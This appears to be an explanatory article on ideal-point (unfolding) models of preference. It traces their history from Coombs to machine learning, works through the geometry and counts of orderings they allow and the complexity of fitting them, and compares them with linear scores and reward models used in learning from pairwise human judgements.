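# Ideal-point models of preference and their use in learning from pairwise human judgements

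## What an ideal-point model says and where it came from

An ideal-point model is a mathematical model of preference. It represents each person and each item they might choose as a point in the same space. A person's point stands for what they would like best, and the model predicts that they will prefer whichever of two items is nearer to that point. Psychologists developed the first such models around 1950 to study attitudes and tastes. Political scientists and market researchers also use them, and since 2011 computer scientists have used them to infer people's preferences from their choices between pairs of items, including the outputs of AI systems.

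Clyde Coombs, the American psychologist who introduced the model, used sugar in coffee as an early example. Gonzalez, in *ABCD Animation*, presents it with five cups that hold from zero to four teaspoons. Someone whose ideal is about two teaspoons ranks the two-teaspoon cup first. The cups with one and three teaspoons come next, in an order that depends on whether the person prefers coffee slightly too bitter or slightly too sweet. If the ideal is 1.8 teaspoons, the cup with one teaspoon is 0.8 away and the cup with three is 1.2 away, so the full ranking is 2, 1, 3, 0, 4. Liking rises with sugar up to the ideal and falls beyond it, a pattern called single-peaked preference.

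Not every taste has this shape, since nearly everyone wants more money and less pain. But people normally prefer some intermediate level of temperature, risk or political conservatism, and disagree about which, according to Tversky (1992) in *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*. Most real choices mix good and bad, and Coombs tried to explain the peak by proposing that "good things satiate" while "bad things escalate". In the coffee case, each further spoonful would add less pleasure and more cloying sweetness than the one before. With George Avrunin, he showed formally how the two assumptions produce single-peaked preferences.

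The model needs only a few terms. An option is one of the things people compare, whether a cup of coffee, a candidate or a chatbot's answer. An embedding gives every option a list of d numbers, the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space, and x_i denotes the point for the i-th of n options. A person's ideal point, u, lies in the same space. No actual option need lie there, just as no cup in the example holds 1.8 teaspoons. The person prefers option x to option y exactly when

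‖x − u‖ < ‖y − u‖,

where the double bars stand for straight-line distance: take the difference on each coordinate, square it, add up the squares and take the square root. On a line this is simply the gap between two numbers. Working through every pair of options in this way yields an ordering, a complete ranking from most to least preferred.

### Unfolding

Coombs had studied at Chicago under L. L. Thurstone, who measured attitudes by assuming a random process behind people's choices and estimating its parameters from how often they chose one thing over another. Tversky reports that Coombs found the assumptions behind this method strong and largely impossible to check. Coombs wanted to see what he could infer from rankings alone. He began developing the model during a year at Harvard in 1948–49 and published it in 1950 in the paper *Psychological Scaling Without a Unit of Measurement*.

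The paper puts options and people on one shared line, the joint scale. Busing (2010), in *Advances in multidimensional unfolding*, quotes the image that gives the unfolding method its name. The line has a hinge at a person's ideal point. Folding the left half over onto the right puts the options from both halves in order of their distance from the hinge, and that order is the person's ranking. Gonzalez compares the line to a string with paper tags. When someone picks up the string at the ideal point, the tags hang from top to bottom in order of preference.

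A researcher has the opposite task of recovering the unknown line from the rankings, which is called unfolding. *Ranking patterns of unfolding models of codimension one* (2010) notes that *unfolding model* and *ideal-point model* are two names for the same thing. A single ranking is of little help because it is compatible with many joint scales, which is the problem Hettmansperger and Thomas (2025) start from in *Estimation of J Scales for Unidimensional Unfolding*. For example, any ranking fits a line on which the options lie in that order and the person is beyond the first of them. The researcher therefore has to combine rankings from different people, assuming that they all share one line.

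### Four options on a line

If four options A, B, C and D lie at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line, a person prefers A to B when their ideal point is to the left of 0.5, the midpoint between the two, and B to A when it is to the right. The six pairs have midpoints at 0.5 (A and B), 1.5 (A and C), 2 (B and C), 3.5 (A and D), 4 (B and D) and 5 (C and D), which cut the line into seven stretches. The ordering is ABCD in the leftmost stretch. As the ideal point moves right, two neighbours in the ordering swap each time it passes a midpoint, until the ordering is reversed to DCBA, as Kamiya, Orlik and colleagues (2004) describe in *Ranking Patterns of the Unfolding Model and Arrangements*.

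The table follows that journey for these positions, and then for a second layout with the options at 0, 4, 6 and 7.

| Ideal point, options at 0, 1, 3, 7 | Ordering | Ideal point, options at 0, 4, 6, 7 | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | ABCD | below 2 | ABCD |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | BACD | 2 to 3 | BACD |
| 1.5 to 2 | BCAD | 3 to 3.5 | BCAD |
| 2 to 3.5 | CBAD | 3.5 to 5 | BCDA |
| 3.5 to 4 | CBDA | 5 to 5.5 | CBDA |
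| 4 to 5 | CDBA | 5.5 to 6.5 | CDBA |
| above 5 | DCBA | above 6.5 | DCBA |

Only the middle row differs. In the first layout, an ideal point at 2.5 is 0.5 from C, 1.5 from B, 2.5 from A and 4.5 from D, so someone with that ideal point ranks them CBAD. No ideal point in the second layout gives that ordering, and none in the first gives BCDA.

A person who ranks the options CBAD prefers C to B, so their ideal point is to the right of the midpoint (B + C)/2. They also prefer A to D, which puts it to the left of (A + D)/2. Both can hold only if B + C is less than A + D, or equivalently, if B − A is less than D − C. So one person with the ranking CBAD is enough to establish that the gap between A and B is smaller than the gap between C and D. One person with the ranking BCDA would establish the reverse, so the two rankings cannot both occur among people who share a line and follow the rule without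 error. Van Blokland-Vogelesang (1993), in *Unimodal Social Preference Curves in Unidimensional Unfolding*, gives the same pair of cases in general form.

This is what Coombs meant by scaling without a unit. The people in the example only ranked the options, but we can infer something about the distances between options from their rankings. Multiplying all the positions by ten leaves every ordering unchanged, so rankings can't show how large a gap is. Rankings of these four options also can't show whether the gap AB is larger than the gap BC, because moving B from 1 to 2 in the first layout makes AB larger but leaves the same seven orderings. The result is a partial ranking of the gaps. Coombs wrote that the resulting scale "falls logically between an interval scale and an ordinal scale", meaning between a scale like degrees Celsius, where equal steps mean equal amounts, and one that gives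 only an order.

The researcher also does not need to know the order of the options beforehand. The option furthest from any point on a line is always at one of the ends, which is why every ordering in the table ends in A or D. The options that people rank last are therefore the ends of the line. If all seven orderings appear, only ABCD and DCBA are mirror images of each other, and they give the order of the options in between.

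Van Schuur (1985), in *Techniques for secondary analysis*, describes a small study in which two Dutch investigators showed psychologists four statements about what shapes people. The statements were roughly that (A) the right environment can change people in any direction, (B) people change when they understand their situation, (C) emotions drive behaviour more than reason does, and (D) inborn characteristics largely determine what someone becomes. The psychologists gave six different rankings: ABCD, BACD, BCAD, CBAD, CDBA and DCBA. All six are in the left half of the table, where CBDA is the only ranking that nobody gave. The answers therefore fit a single line from nurture to nature. Because CBAD is among them, the statements about environment and understanding must lie closer together on that line than those about emotions and inborn traits.

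Van Schuur observes that rankings this clean are mostly found in textbooks, and he blames the lack of a satisfactory way to unfold imperfect ones for the technique's unpopularity up to then. There is also no quick test for a perfect fit. Suppes and Zinnes, in *Basic Measurement Theory* (1963), stated the model formally and listed some necessary conditions, such as that each person's preferences must form a consistent ranking. They knew of no simple sufficient conditions, though with few options, inspecting the rankings is usually enough to tell whether they fit.

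Data can contradict the model because it rules out many preference orderings. When four options have fixed positions on a line, most of their 24 possible orderings cannot occur. In Tversky's political example, the candidates differ only from left to right, so under the model no voter can rank both a left-wing and a right-wing candidate above one in the centre. If many voters do, either they are not judging by distance or they are judging by more than left-right position.

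### More dimensions, voting and machine learning

The second possibility led to the first large extension, in 1960, when Joseph Bennett and William Hays let the options vary on several attributes at once. In their example, which Busing quotes, each hobby has a position on every attribute, and each person has a most preferred level of every attribute. Those levels describe the person's ideal hobby, and people rank hobbies by their distance from it. The midpoint between two options becomes a bisecting hyperplane, the set of all points equally far from both. It is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three.

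When there is more than one attribute, the choice of units matters. Someone's ideal coffee might have two teaspoons of sugar and 30 millilitres of milk. A cup with two teaspoons of sugar and 35 millilitres of milk is 5 units from that ideal. A cup with no sugar and 31 millilitres of milk is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2, units away, so the model predicts that the person will choose it. If sugar is measured in grams instead, at about four to the teaspoon, the unsweetened cup is about 8 units away and the prediction reverses. The choice of attributes matters too. Coombs and his wife Lolagene, who worked on fertility, studied the families people wished for in many countries. Tversky reports that they found an ideal number of children and an ideal balance of the sexes described the answers better than an ideal number of boys and an ideal number of girls.

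Finding the positions from rankings proved hard. Coombs's procedures relied on rules of thumb that were difficult to program. The algorithms that followed in the 1960s moved the points until the distances matched the rankings as well as possible, but they often produced useless solutions. If all the people are at one point and all the options at another, every distance is the same and no ranking is clearly violated, so one early measure of fit scored this arrangement as perfect. Better measures excluded it, but the algorithms then produced similar ones. In Busing's running example, 21 business students and their wives ranked 15 breakfast items. One well-known program placed most of the items on a circle around a large group of the judges, which reveals almost nothing about who prefers which items.

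The same geometry arose separately in the study of politics, from Harold Hotelling's work on competition in 1929, Duncan Black's on committees in 1948 and Anthony Downs's on parties in 1957. Voters and candidates have positions on one or more issues, and voters favour the candidate nearest to them. Majority voting can produce a cycle, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A. This cannot happen if an odd number of voters all have ideal points on a single line, because the majority's ranking is then the ranking of the median voter, as Kamiya and colleagues explain. For example, three people at 0.2, 2.5 and 6 in the first layout above rank the options ABCD, CBAD and DCBA. A majority vote on each pair gives CBAD, the ranking of the person in the middle.

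The model entered machine learning with Jamieson and Nowak's *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011). Coombs had used rankings to find the positions of both the options and the people, whereas Jamieson and Nowak took the options' positions as given, for instance from earlier data on how similar the options are, and looked for one person's ranking. Because the options are fixed in advance, they cannot all collapse onto one spot. The data were pairwise comparisons, in which a person says which of two options they prefer, and each answer shows which side of the options' bisecting hyperplane the ideal point lies on. Jamieson and Nowak give the example of an eye test. There are millions of possible lens prescriptions, but a doctor can find a good one by asking "better or worse?" a handful of times, presumably because the doctor has a sense of how prescriptions are related and can search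 among them.

### Comparisons, scores and human feedback

Real people contradict themselves, and a rule that names a winner for every pair has no room for that. The usual remedy is to predict a probability. In the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, each option has a score s, and the probability that a person prefers x to y is

1 / (1 + e^−(s_x − s_y)).

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores, one of several possible link functions. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two gives about 0.88. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Basic Measurement Theory* proves that such scores exist whenever the odds multiply along a chain, so that if people choose A over B by two to one and B over C by three to one, they choose A over C by six to one.

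Developers of AI systems use this model to turn human judgements into a training signal. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Developers then train a reward model, usually a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, to score the chosen answers higher than the rejected ones. They use the Bradley–Terry formula to measure how well the reward model predicts the choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they next train the language model to produce answers that score higher. In the lecture slides *Human Preference Models*, Truong writes the goal of this step as the average reward minus β times a penalty. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of a reference model, such as the same model before this training. A larger β penalises this movement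 more heavily. A more recent method, direct preference optimisation, uses the algebra of this goal to train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

The Bradley–Terry formula converts a difference in scores into a probability, whatever the source of the scores. An ideal-point model can supply them, for example by setting an option's score to minus its squared distance from the ideal point. For the person at 2.5 on the line above, B then scores −2.25 and C scores −0.25, so the predicted probability of choosing C over B is 0.88 rather than 1. Truong lists the approach among the standard models of choice. He mentions that it can sometimes learn preferences faster by exploiting the geometry, but that the embedding may be a strong assumption and someone has to choose the distance.

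## Which orderings the geometry allows

An embedding is a stronger assumption the more orderings it rules out. Once the options' positions are fixed, geometry determines how many that is.

### From comparisons to cells

A person with ideal point u prefers x to y when the squared distance ‖x − u‖² is smaller than ‖y − u‖². Multiplying out the squares produces the term ‖u‖² on both sides. It cancels, which leaves

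2(y − x) · u < ‖y‖² − ‖x‖².

Here ‖x‖ is the distance of x from the origin, and the dot means the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The options are fixed, so u is the only unknown, and it appears only in a weighted sum of its coordinates. The two sides are equal when u lies on the bisecting hyperplane of x and y, which passes through their midpoint at a right angle to the line joining them.

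With x at (0, 0) and y at (4, 2), the condition for preferring x simplifies to 2u₁ + u₂ < 5, where u₁ and u₂ are the coordinates of the ideal point. Someone whose ideal point is (1, 1) prefers x because the left side equals 3, while someone whose ideal point is (3, 1) prefers y because it equals 7. Each answer therefore places the ideal point on one side of the hyperplane 2u₁ + u₂ = 5.

Each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs among n options has its own hyperplane, and together these hyperplanes divide the space into cells. Two people in the same cell are on the same side of every hyperplane, so they agree about every pair and have the same ordering. Two people in different cells are separated by at least one hyperplane, so they disagree about at least one pair. Each cell therefore corresponds to a different ordering, and the number of possible orderings equals the number of cells. This count leaves out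 only people whose ideal points lie exactly on a hyperplane, which makes them indifferent between two options.

The hyperplanes depend on each other. In the plane, the bisectors of three options A, B and C at the corners of a triangle all meet at one point, because a point equally far from A and B, and equally far from B and C, is also equally far from A and C. The bisectors make six regions, one for each ordering of the options, whereas three lines drawn at random usually enclose a triangle and make seven. A seventh region would require someone to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is impossible if they judge by distance.

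### Counting the cells

Let Q(n, d) be the number of cells for n options in d dimensions. Adding one option to n − 1 others creates n − 1 new pairs, each with its own hyperplane. Each new hyperplane has d − 1 dimensions. The old hyperplanes cut it into pieces, and each piece splits one existing cell in two.

To count the pieces, take the new hyperplane that belongs to A and the added option. People on it are indifferent between those two, so in effect they rank n − 1 options in a space with one dimension fewer. That makes Q(n−1, d−1) pieces. The new hyperplanes do not cut each other up any further, because wherever two of them meet, an old one passes through the same place. The total is

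Q(n, d) = Q(n−1, d) + (n−1) Q(n−1, d−1).

The calculation starts from Q(1, d) = 1, since a single option has only one ordering, and Q(n, 0) = 1, since a space with no dimensions is a single point. For four options, it gives 4 + 3 × 1 = 7 orderings on a line, as in the earlier example, and 6 + 3 × 4 = 18 in the plane.

Bennett and Hays already had a recursive formula for this number, according to *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences* (Dvořák, Pokorný and colleagues, 2025). I. J. Good and Nicolaus Tideman derived the result again in 1977. *Perpendicular dissections of space* (2010) recounts that they used induction and had to prove that the pieces of a hyperplane follow the pattern for fewer options.

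| Options | On a line | In the plane | In three dimensions | All orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 18 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 11 | 46 | 96 | 120 |
| 6 | 16 | 101 | 326 | 720 |
| 10 | 46 | 916 | 10,366 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | 191 | 17,006 | 937,556 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

With ten options, the plane allows about one ordering in 4,000 and the line about one in 79,000.

If four options lie in the plane and D is inside the triangle ABC, nobody can rank D last. D is a weighted average of the other three, so its distance from any ideal point is smaller than the largest of theirs. This rules out the six of the 24 orderings that end in D, and the other 18 all occur.

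Jamieson and Nowak show that, for a fixed number of dimensions d, the number of possible orderings of n options grows in proportion to n^(2d), and more exactly stays within constant multiples of n^(2d)/(2^d d!). The exponent comes from the number of bisecting hyperplanes, which is about n²/2, because k hyperplanes in d dimensions make roughly k^d/d! regions when k is large. The forced meetings of bisectors remove few regions. Ten options in the plane have 45 bisectors, which make at most 916 regions, compared with at most 1,036 for 45 unconstrained lines. *Permutations of point sets in ℝ^d* (Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues, 2021) shows that the ratio of the two numbers approaches 1 as options are added.

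These figures are maximums. They assume that the options are in general position, so that hyperplanes never coincide, run parallel or meet by accident. On a line, this means that no two midpoints coincide. *Application of arrangement theory to unfolding models* (Kamiya, Takemura and Tokushige, 2010) gives an exact condition for any number of dimensions. In the plane, the condition is that no two segments joining pairs of options are parallel, and that three bisectors meet at a point only if they belong to the same three options.

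Options scattered at random meet the condition, but options chosen in a regular pattern for an experiment may not. The five cups in Coombs's coffee example are equally spaced, so several midpoints coincide, and only 8 orderings are possible instead of 11. Carbonero and colleagues prove that n options always allow at least 2n − 2 orderings, and that equally spaced options on a line allow exactly that many. Four options at the corners of a square, as two yes-or-no features would place them, also allow only 8 orderings instead of the 18 in the table.

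### When every ordering is possible

If n options are in general position in d dimensions and n is at most d + 1, each of the n! possible orderings has a cell of ideal points that produces it.

Some point c is equally far from all three corners of the triangle, so a person whose ideal point is c is indifferent between the options. If the ideal point moves away from c, it ends up closer to the options that lie further along the direction of the move than to the others. The direction therefore determines the ordering, and for any ordering of the three corners, some direction puts them in that order. Moving further in the same direction increases the differences between the squared distances but does not change the ordering. The same holds for four options in three dimensions, provided they do not all lie in one plane, and for n options in n − 1 dimensions. Kamiya and colleagues (2004) describe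 the model in this case as "not interesting at all".

An embedding taken from a language model may have thousands of dimensions, while people usually compare only a handful of answers to each prompt. With 4,096 dimensions, an ideal-point model can reproduce any ordering of up to 4,097 answers in general position. If someone ranks four such answers and an ideal point fits the ranking, that is no evidence that they judge by distance, because an ideal point would have fit any ranking they gave.

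Pooling a person's choices across prompts does not necessarily help. Suppose one ideal point u has to account for m comparisons, each between two answers, x and y, to a different prompt. Each comparison puts one linear inequality on u, with direction y − x. If these directions are linearly independent, which is possible for m up to d, then some u satisfies all the inequalities no matter what the person chose. For example, if 1,000 comparisons in 4,096 dimensions meet this condition, some ideal point would match every choice even if the person had decided by coin toss.

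The number of orderings the model allows depends on how many dimensions the options differ in. If the options all lie close to a plane inside the larger space, the number of orderings possible in a plane is the better guide. If they don't, a researcher has to restrict the model further to make it testable, for instance by using fewer dimensions or by requiring people's ideal points to be mixtures of a few shared ones. The researcher can also check the model's predictions on comparisons that weren't used to find the ideal point.

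The restriction also disappears when there are few enough people, if the researcher can choose the positions of the options as well as the ideal points. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) presents a construction by Anna Bogomolnaia and Jean-François Laslier that fits any N rankings in N dimensions. Each person gets their own axis, on which an option's coordinate is −1 if the person ranks it first, −2 if second, and so on. The person's ideal point lies far out on the positive side of that axis, so the differences in its distance to the options depend almost entirely on that one coordinate.

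In general, the number of dimensions cannot be reduced much further. If four people rank four options ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, no placement of the people and options in a plane reproduces all four rankings. With five people and five options, the same cyclic pattern does not fit in three dimensions.

### Single-peaked orderings that no ideal point gives

On a line, every ideal point gives a single-peaked ordering, but the converse is false. For n options in a fixed left-to-right order, there are 2^(n−1) single-peaked orderings. If we fill the places from last to first, the last place must go to one of the two end options, the next-to-last to one of the two ends of what remains, and so on until one option is left for first place. That makes n − 1 choices between two options.

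Four options have 8 single-peaked orderings, but once their positions on the line are fixed, the ideal-point model allows at most 7 of them. For ten options the numbers are 512 and 46. The counts differ because a single-peaked preference can rank options to the left of the favourite against options to the right in any way, while the ideal-point model ranks them all by distance from the ideal point.

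Suppose that four cups of coffee, A, B, C and D, hold 0, 1, 3 and 7 teaspoons of sugar. Someone likes B best and finds each sweeter cup worse than the last, but cannot stand unsweetened coffee. Their ordering is BCDA, which is single-peaked but absent from the earlier table for this layout. Preferring B to C requires an ideal point below 2, and preferring D to A requires one above 3.5, so no ideal point produces this ordering. This person minds too little sugar much more than too much, but in a model based on distance, a teaspoon too little counts the same as a teaspoon too much.

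A researcher who is free to move the options could still fit this person, since the earlier layout at 0, 4, 6 and 7 allows BCDA. That amounts to saying that the step from no sugar to one teaspoon feels larger than all the later steps together. With several people, even this freedom may not be enough. Chen, Pruhs and Woeginger (2015), in *The one-dimensional Euclidean domain*, give an example in which three people rank six options as follows:

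CBADEF, CDBEFA, EDCFBA.

Alphabetical order and its reverse are the only orders of the options that make all three rankings single-peaked. The rankings are also single-crossing, which means the three people can be ordered so that the preference between any two options changes at most once from one end to the other. Every group on a shared line must have this property, but although these rankings have it, no placement of the people and options on a line produces all three.

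The reason is that three orderings impose contradictory conditions on the gaps between options. The person who answers CBADEF prefers C to B and A to D, which, as in the earlier four-option example, is possible only if the gap between A and B is smaller than the gap between C and D. The person who answers EDCFBA prefers E to D and C to F, so the gap between C and D must be smaller than the gap between E and F. The person who answers CDBEFA prefers B to E and F to A, so the gap between E and F must be smaller than the gap between A and B.

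### Deciding whether rankings fit the model

A group's rankings are single-peaked exactly when they contain neither of two forbidden patterns. Suppes and Zinnes had looked for comparably simple conditions for the ideal-point model on a line, but Chen and colleagues proved that no finite list of forbidden patterns can work. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a group of 2k people and 4k options that does not fit on a line but does fit if any one person is removed. The list would need a separate entry for each of these groups, and there are infinitely many of them.

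If the left-to-right order of the options is known, a computer can nevertheless check efficiently whether any positions fit the preferences. Each preference becomes a linear inequality between an ideal point and a midpoint. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of such inequalities, either finds positions that satisfy them all or shows that none exist.

The hard part is choosing the order of the options. If the order is ABCD, the rankings BCDA and CBAD cannot both occur. But if A, C, B and D lie at −4, −1, 1 and 4, a person at 1 gives the first ranking and a person at −1 gives the second. Both rankings are single-peaked in either order, so single-peakedness alone is not enough to choose between them, and the number of candidate orders can grow exponentially with the number of options.

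Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne solved this problem in 1994. For a given order of the options, they add two imaginary people at the far ends of the line, one who ranks the options from left to right and one who ranks them from right to left, and test whether the enlarged group is still single-crossing. They proved that if any order fits the rankings, every order that passes this test does, so one run of linear programming is enough. The running time is polynomial in the number of people and options.

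Vicki Knoblauch published another efficient algorithm in 2010, and Edith Elkind and Piotr Faliszewski published a third in 2014. Neither paper cites Doignon and Falmagne. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* suggests that economists and computer scientists had overlooked the earlier work because it used the vocabulary of psychology, where the subject was still called unfolding.

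The problem is much harder in two or more dimensions. In *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences*, Peters (2016) proved that for any fixed number of dimensions above one, it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It is therefore NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it would also give efficient algorithms for a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

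The proof starts from a geometric puzzle already known to be this hard. Given which side of each of several lines each of several points must lie on, the task is to decide whether such points and lines exist. Peters turns every line into a pair of options and every point into a person. Everyone ranks the pairs in the same order, but within each pair, each person ranks first the option on their own side of the line. If some embedding fits these rankings, the bisectors of the pairs are the required lines. Conversely, if the lines exist, Peters places the two options of each pair far out on opposite sides of their line, with each pair further out than the one before, which produces the required rankings. An efficient test for rankings would therefore also solve the puzzle efficiently.

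Peters also showed that some sets of rankings fit only if the coordinates have exponentially many digits, so an algorithm would need exponential time just to write the positions down. The problem may be easier with other distance measures, such as city-block distance, which adds up the differences on each coordinate. With city-block distance, the problem is in NP, meaning a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), it is still an open question whether this version is NP-hard.

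All of this applies when the options' positions are unknown. If an embedding is given, as in Jamieson and Nowak's approach, each comparison is a linear inequality in u. Linear programming can then quickly determine whether a single ideal point accounts for all of a person's answers, in any number of dimensions.

Hardness results concern the worst case, and real data may be easier. Peters tried a general solver for polynomial inequalities on sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. Except for trivial cases with three options, it settled none of them within an hour. Dvořák and colleagues did much better with methods designed for the plane. Of the 7,743 PrefLib datasets that consist of complete rankings, they showed that 383 fit in the plane and 7,300 do not, leaving 60 undecided. They settled 98.7 per cent of the datasets in less than a second each.

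One of their tests uses the count of cells. For instance, if people give more than 18 different rankings of four options, no embedding in the plane can fit them all. Another is based on a pattern of three people and eight options, which alone was enough to rule out 6,914 of the datasets. In this pattern, one option, O, serves as a reference. Each of the other seven options corresponds to a different group of one, two or all three of the people, and exactly the people in that group prefer it to O.

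This is impossible in the plane. Each person's ideal point is the center of a circle through O, and the person prefers an option to O exactly when it lies inside that circle. Three circles that share a point divide the plane into at most seven regions, but the pattern requires eight, one for each of the seven options and one for the area outside all three circles.

More than half of the datasets belong to a single collection of sports seasons, where the rankings presumably record results rather than anyone's taste. The tests also require every ranking to fit perfectly, so one careless answer can rule out an embedding that fits everyone else. The 94 per cent figure therefore can't be read as the share of human preferences that do not fit in the plane.

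## How distance scores differ from linear scores and from unrestricted reward functions

A reward model gives every option a score, and distance from an ideal point is one way to compute it. The simplest alternative is a linear score, w · x, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. At the other extreme, the score can be any function of the features. Expanding the squared distance shows how the ideal-point model relates to both.

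### A linear score with a penalty on length

If an option's score is minus its squared distance from the ideal point, then

−‖x − u‖² = 2u · x − ‖x‖² − ‖u‖².

As before, the last term is the same for every option, so it has no effect on choices. The rest is a linear score with weights 2u, minus the squared length of x. Only the linear score depends on the person.

For the coffee drinker whose ideal is 1.8 teaspoons of sugar, the two parts are as follows.

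| Teaspoons, x | Linear part, 3.6x | Penalty, −x² | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | −1 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 7.2 | −4 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 10.8 | −9 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 14.4 | −16 | −1.6 |

The sums give the ranking 2, 1, 3, 0, 4, as before. Each spoonful adds 3.6 to the linear part, while the penalty grows by 1, then 3, then 5, then 7, so the third and fourth spoonfuls lower the sum.

A linear score cannot express a preference for an amount inside the range over both extremes. With one feature, the score either rises or falls across the whole range, so the favourite is always at one end. With more features, an option that is a weighted average of others gets the same weighted average of their scores, so it can never score higher than all of them.

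A linear score allows fewer orderings than a distance score. In the plane, each pair of options swaps order twice as the weight vector w turns through a full circle, so there are at most n(n−1) orderings of n options. For ten options, the maximum is 90, compared with 916 for ideal points.

### Moving the ideal point far away

The ideal-point model can reproduce any ordering that a linear score produces without ties. Suppose option A is at (1, 0), option B is at (2, 3), and someone cares only about the first feature, so that w = (1, 0). The linear scores are 1 for A and 2 for B, so B ranks higher. An ideal point at (3, 0) reverses this order, because its squared distance is 4 from A and 10 from B. Moving the ideal point to (10, 0) restores it, with squared distances of 81 and 73. The order switches when the ideal point passes (6, 0).

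In general, we can place the ideal point at tw, where t is a large number. Dividing the score by 2t and dropping the constant leaves

w · x − ‖x‖² / 2t,

and the penalty shrinks towards zero as t grows. Options that a person likes equally lie on a sphere around the ideal point, and a small piece of a huge sphere is almost flat. For any finite set of options, some finite t is large enough to reproduce every strict preference. If two options tie on the linear score, the shorter one wins however large t is. Jamieson and Nowak mention that their model contains linear scores, and Bogomolnaia and Laslier's way of fitting N rankings in N dimensions uses the same idea.

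As the ideal point moves farther away, an ideal-point model approaches the linear model's choice probabilities only if its scores are also divided by 2t. With the ideal point at (100, 0), the squared distances from A and B differ by 188, so the Bradley–Terry formula makes the choice of B practically certain. The linear scores differ by 1, which gives B a probability of 0.73. Dividing the squared distances by 2t = 200 reduces their difference to 0.94, which gives a probability of 0.72.

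### Options of equal length

If all options have the same length, they lie on a sphere around the origin and incur the same penalty. Ranking them by distance from u then gives the same order as ranking them by the inner product u · x, as *Maximum Inner-Product Search using Tree Data-structures* (2012) points out. For example, the options (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) all have length 1. With an ideal point at (1, 2), their inner products are 1, 2.2 and 2, and their squared distances are 4, 1.6 and 2. The second option ranks first under both scores, even though it lies between the other two on the circle. No option on a sphere is a weighted average of the others, so a linear score can make any of them the favourite.

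Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre note in *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (2022) that machine learning developers usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is the inner product after scaling every vector to length 1. For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity and distance give the same ordering.

Adding one coordinate to each option can place options of unequal length on a sphere. *Fast and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search for High-Dimensional LLM Embeddings* (2026) uses this method so that software built to find the nearest vector can find the one with the largest inner product. If R is at least the length of the longest option, each option x gets the extra coordinate √(R² − ‖x‖²), and w gets a zero. In the example of A and B, R² can be 13, so A moves to (1, 0, √12) and B to (2, 3, 0). Their squared distances from (1, 0, 0) are 12 and 10. B is closer, so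 it wins, as it does under the linear score, and the ideal point no longer has to be far away.

*GleanVec* (2024) gives the reverse conversion, from a ranking by distance to a ranking by a linear score, by appending the coordinate −½‖x‖² to each option and a 1 to the ideal point. One extra dimension is therefore enough to convert in either direction. The ideal-point model is the special case of this linear model in which everyone's weight on the extra coordinate is 1. A person with a weight of zero would have an ordinary linear preference, and a person with a negative weight would have a least favourite point and prefer options further from it.

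### Two favourites

Some people like iced coffee at 5 °C and hot coffee at 65 °C but dislike lukewarm coffee at 35 °C. No single ideal temperature fits these preferences, just as no ideal point fits the voter in the earlier example who ranks both a left-wing and a right-wing candidate above one in the centre. A linear score does not fit them either, because it always ranks the lukewarm coffee between the other two.

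We can remove the difficulty by using a different feature, the distance of each cup's temperature from 35 °C. The iced and hot cups are then both at 30 and the lukewarm cup is at 0, so an ideal point at 30 fits. Whether a person has an ideal point therefore depends on the embedding as well as on their taste.

### Learning the embedding

A flexible enough embedding can accommodate anyone. Suppose that one person's scores are given by some function r(x) that never exceeds a number C. We can embed each option on a line at

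f(x) = √(C − r(x))

and put the ideal point at u = 0. Minus the squared distance is then r(x) − C, which differs from the original score only by a constant. If iced, hot and lukewarm coffee have scores of 3, 2 and 0, and C is 4, the embedding puts them at 1, 1.41 and 2. Minus the squared distances are −1, −2 and −4, so every difference between scores is unchanged, and so is every predicted probability.

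The extra coordinate from the previous example can also be used with N people. Each person gets one axis, and an option's coordinate on that axis is half that person's score for it. The extra coordinate then puts all the options on a sphere, which is possible as long as the scores are bounded. Each person's ideal point is at 1 on their own axis and at 0 on all the others. The table shows this for two people with different tastes in coffee.

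| | Iced | Lukewarm | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person's score | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Second person's score | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Embedding | (2, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 0) |
| Squared distance from (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Squared distance from (0, 1, 0) | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Every squared distance is 6 minus the corresponding score, so N + 1 dimensions are enough for any N people with bounded scores, however many options there are. If the ideal points are arranged to span only N − 1 dimensions, N dimensions are enough.

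Fewer dimensions are not always enough. According to *2-Dimensional Euclidean Preferences* (2022), Bogomolnaia and Laslier found rankings of 2^N options by N people that do not fit in N − 1 dimensions. The earlier pattern of three people and eight options that does not fit in the plane is the case N = 3. Three people's rankings of up to seven options always fit in the plane.

For an AI developer, f would be an encoder, a neural network that turns each answer into a point. If the encoder can learn any function and has a dimension available for each person, the assumption that people judge by distance doesn't rule out any pattern of preferences. The assumption matters in three situations.

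Jamieson and Nowak use a fixed embedding. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) describe *PAL*, a reward model with one version based on distances and another on inner products. They call it a strong assumption that distance in an AI model's existing embedding matches human judgement, and train a further map instead.

The map can also be too simple. A Mahalanobis distance, for instance, reweights and combines the features through a matrix M. A point that lies between two others stays between them, so no ideal temperature fits a person who ranks lukewarm coffee below both hot and cold.

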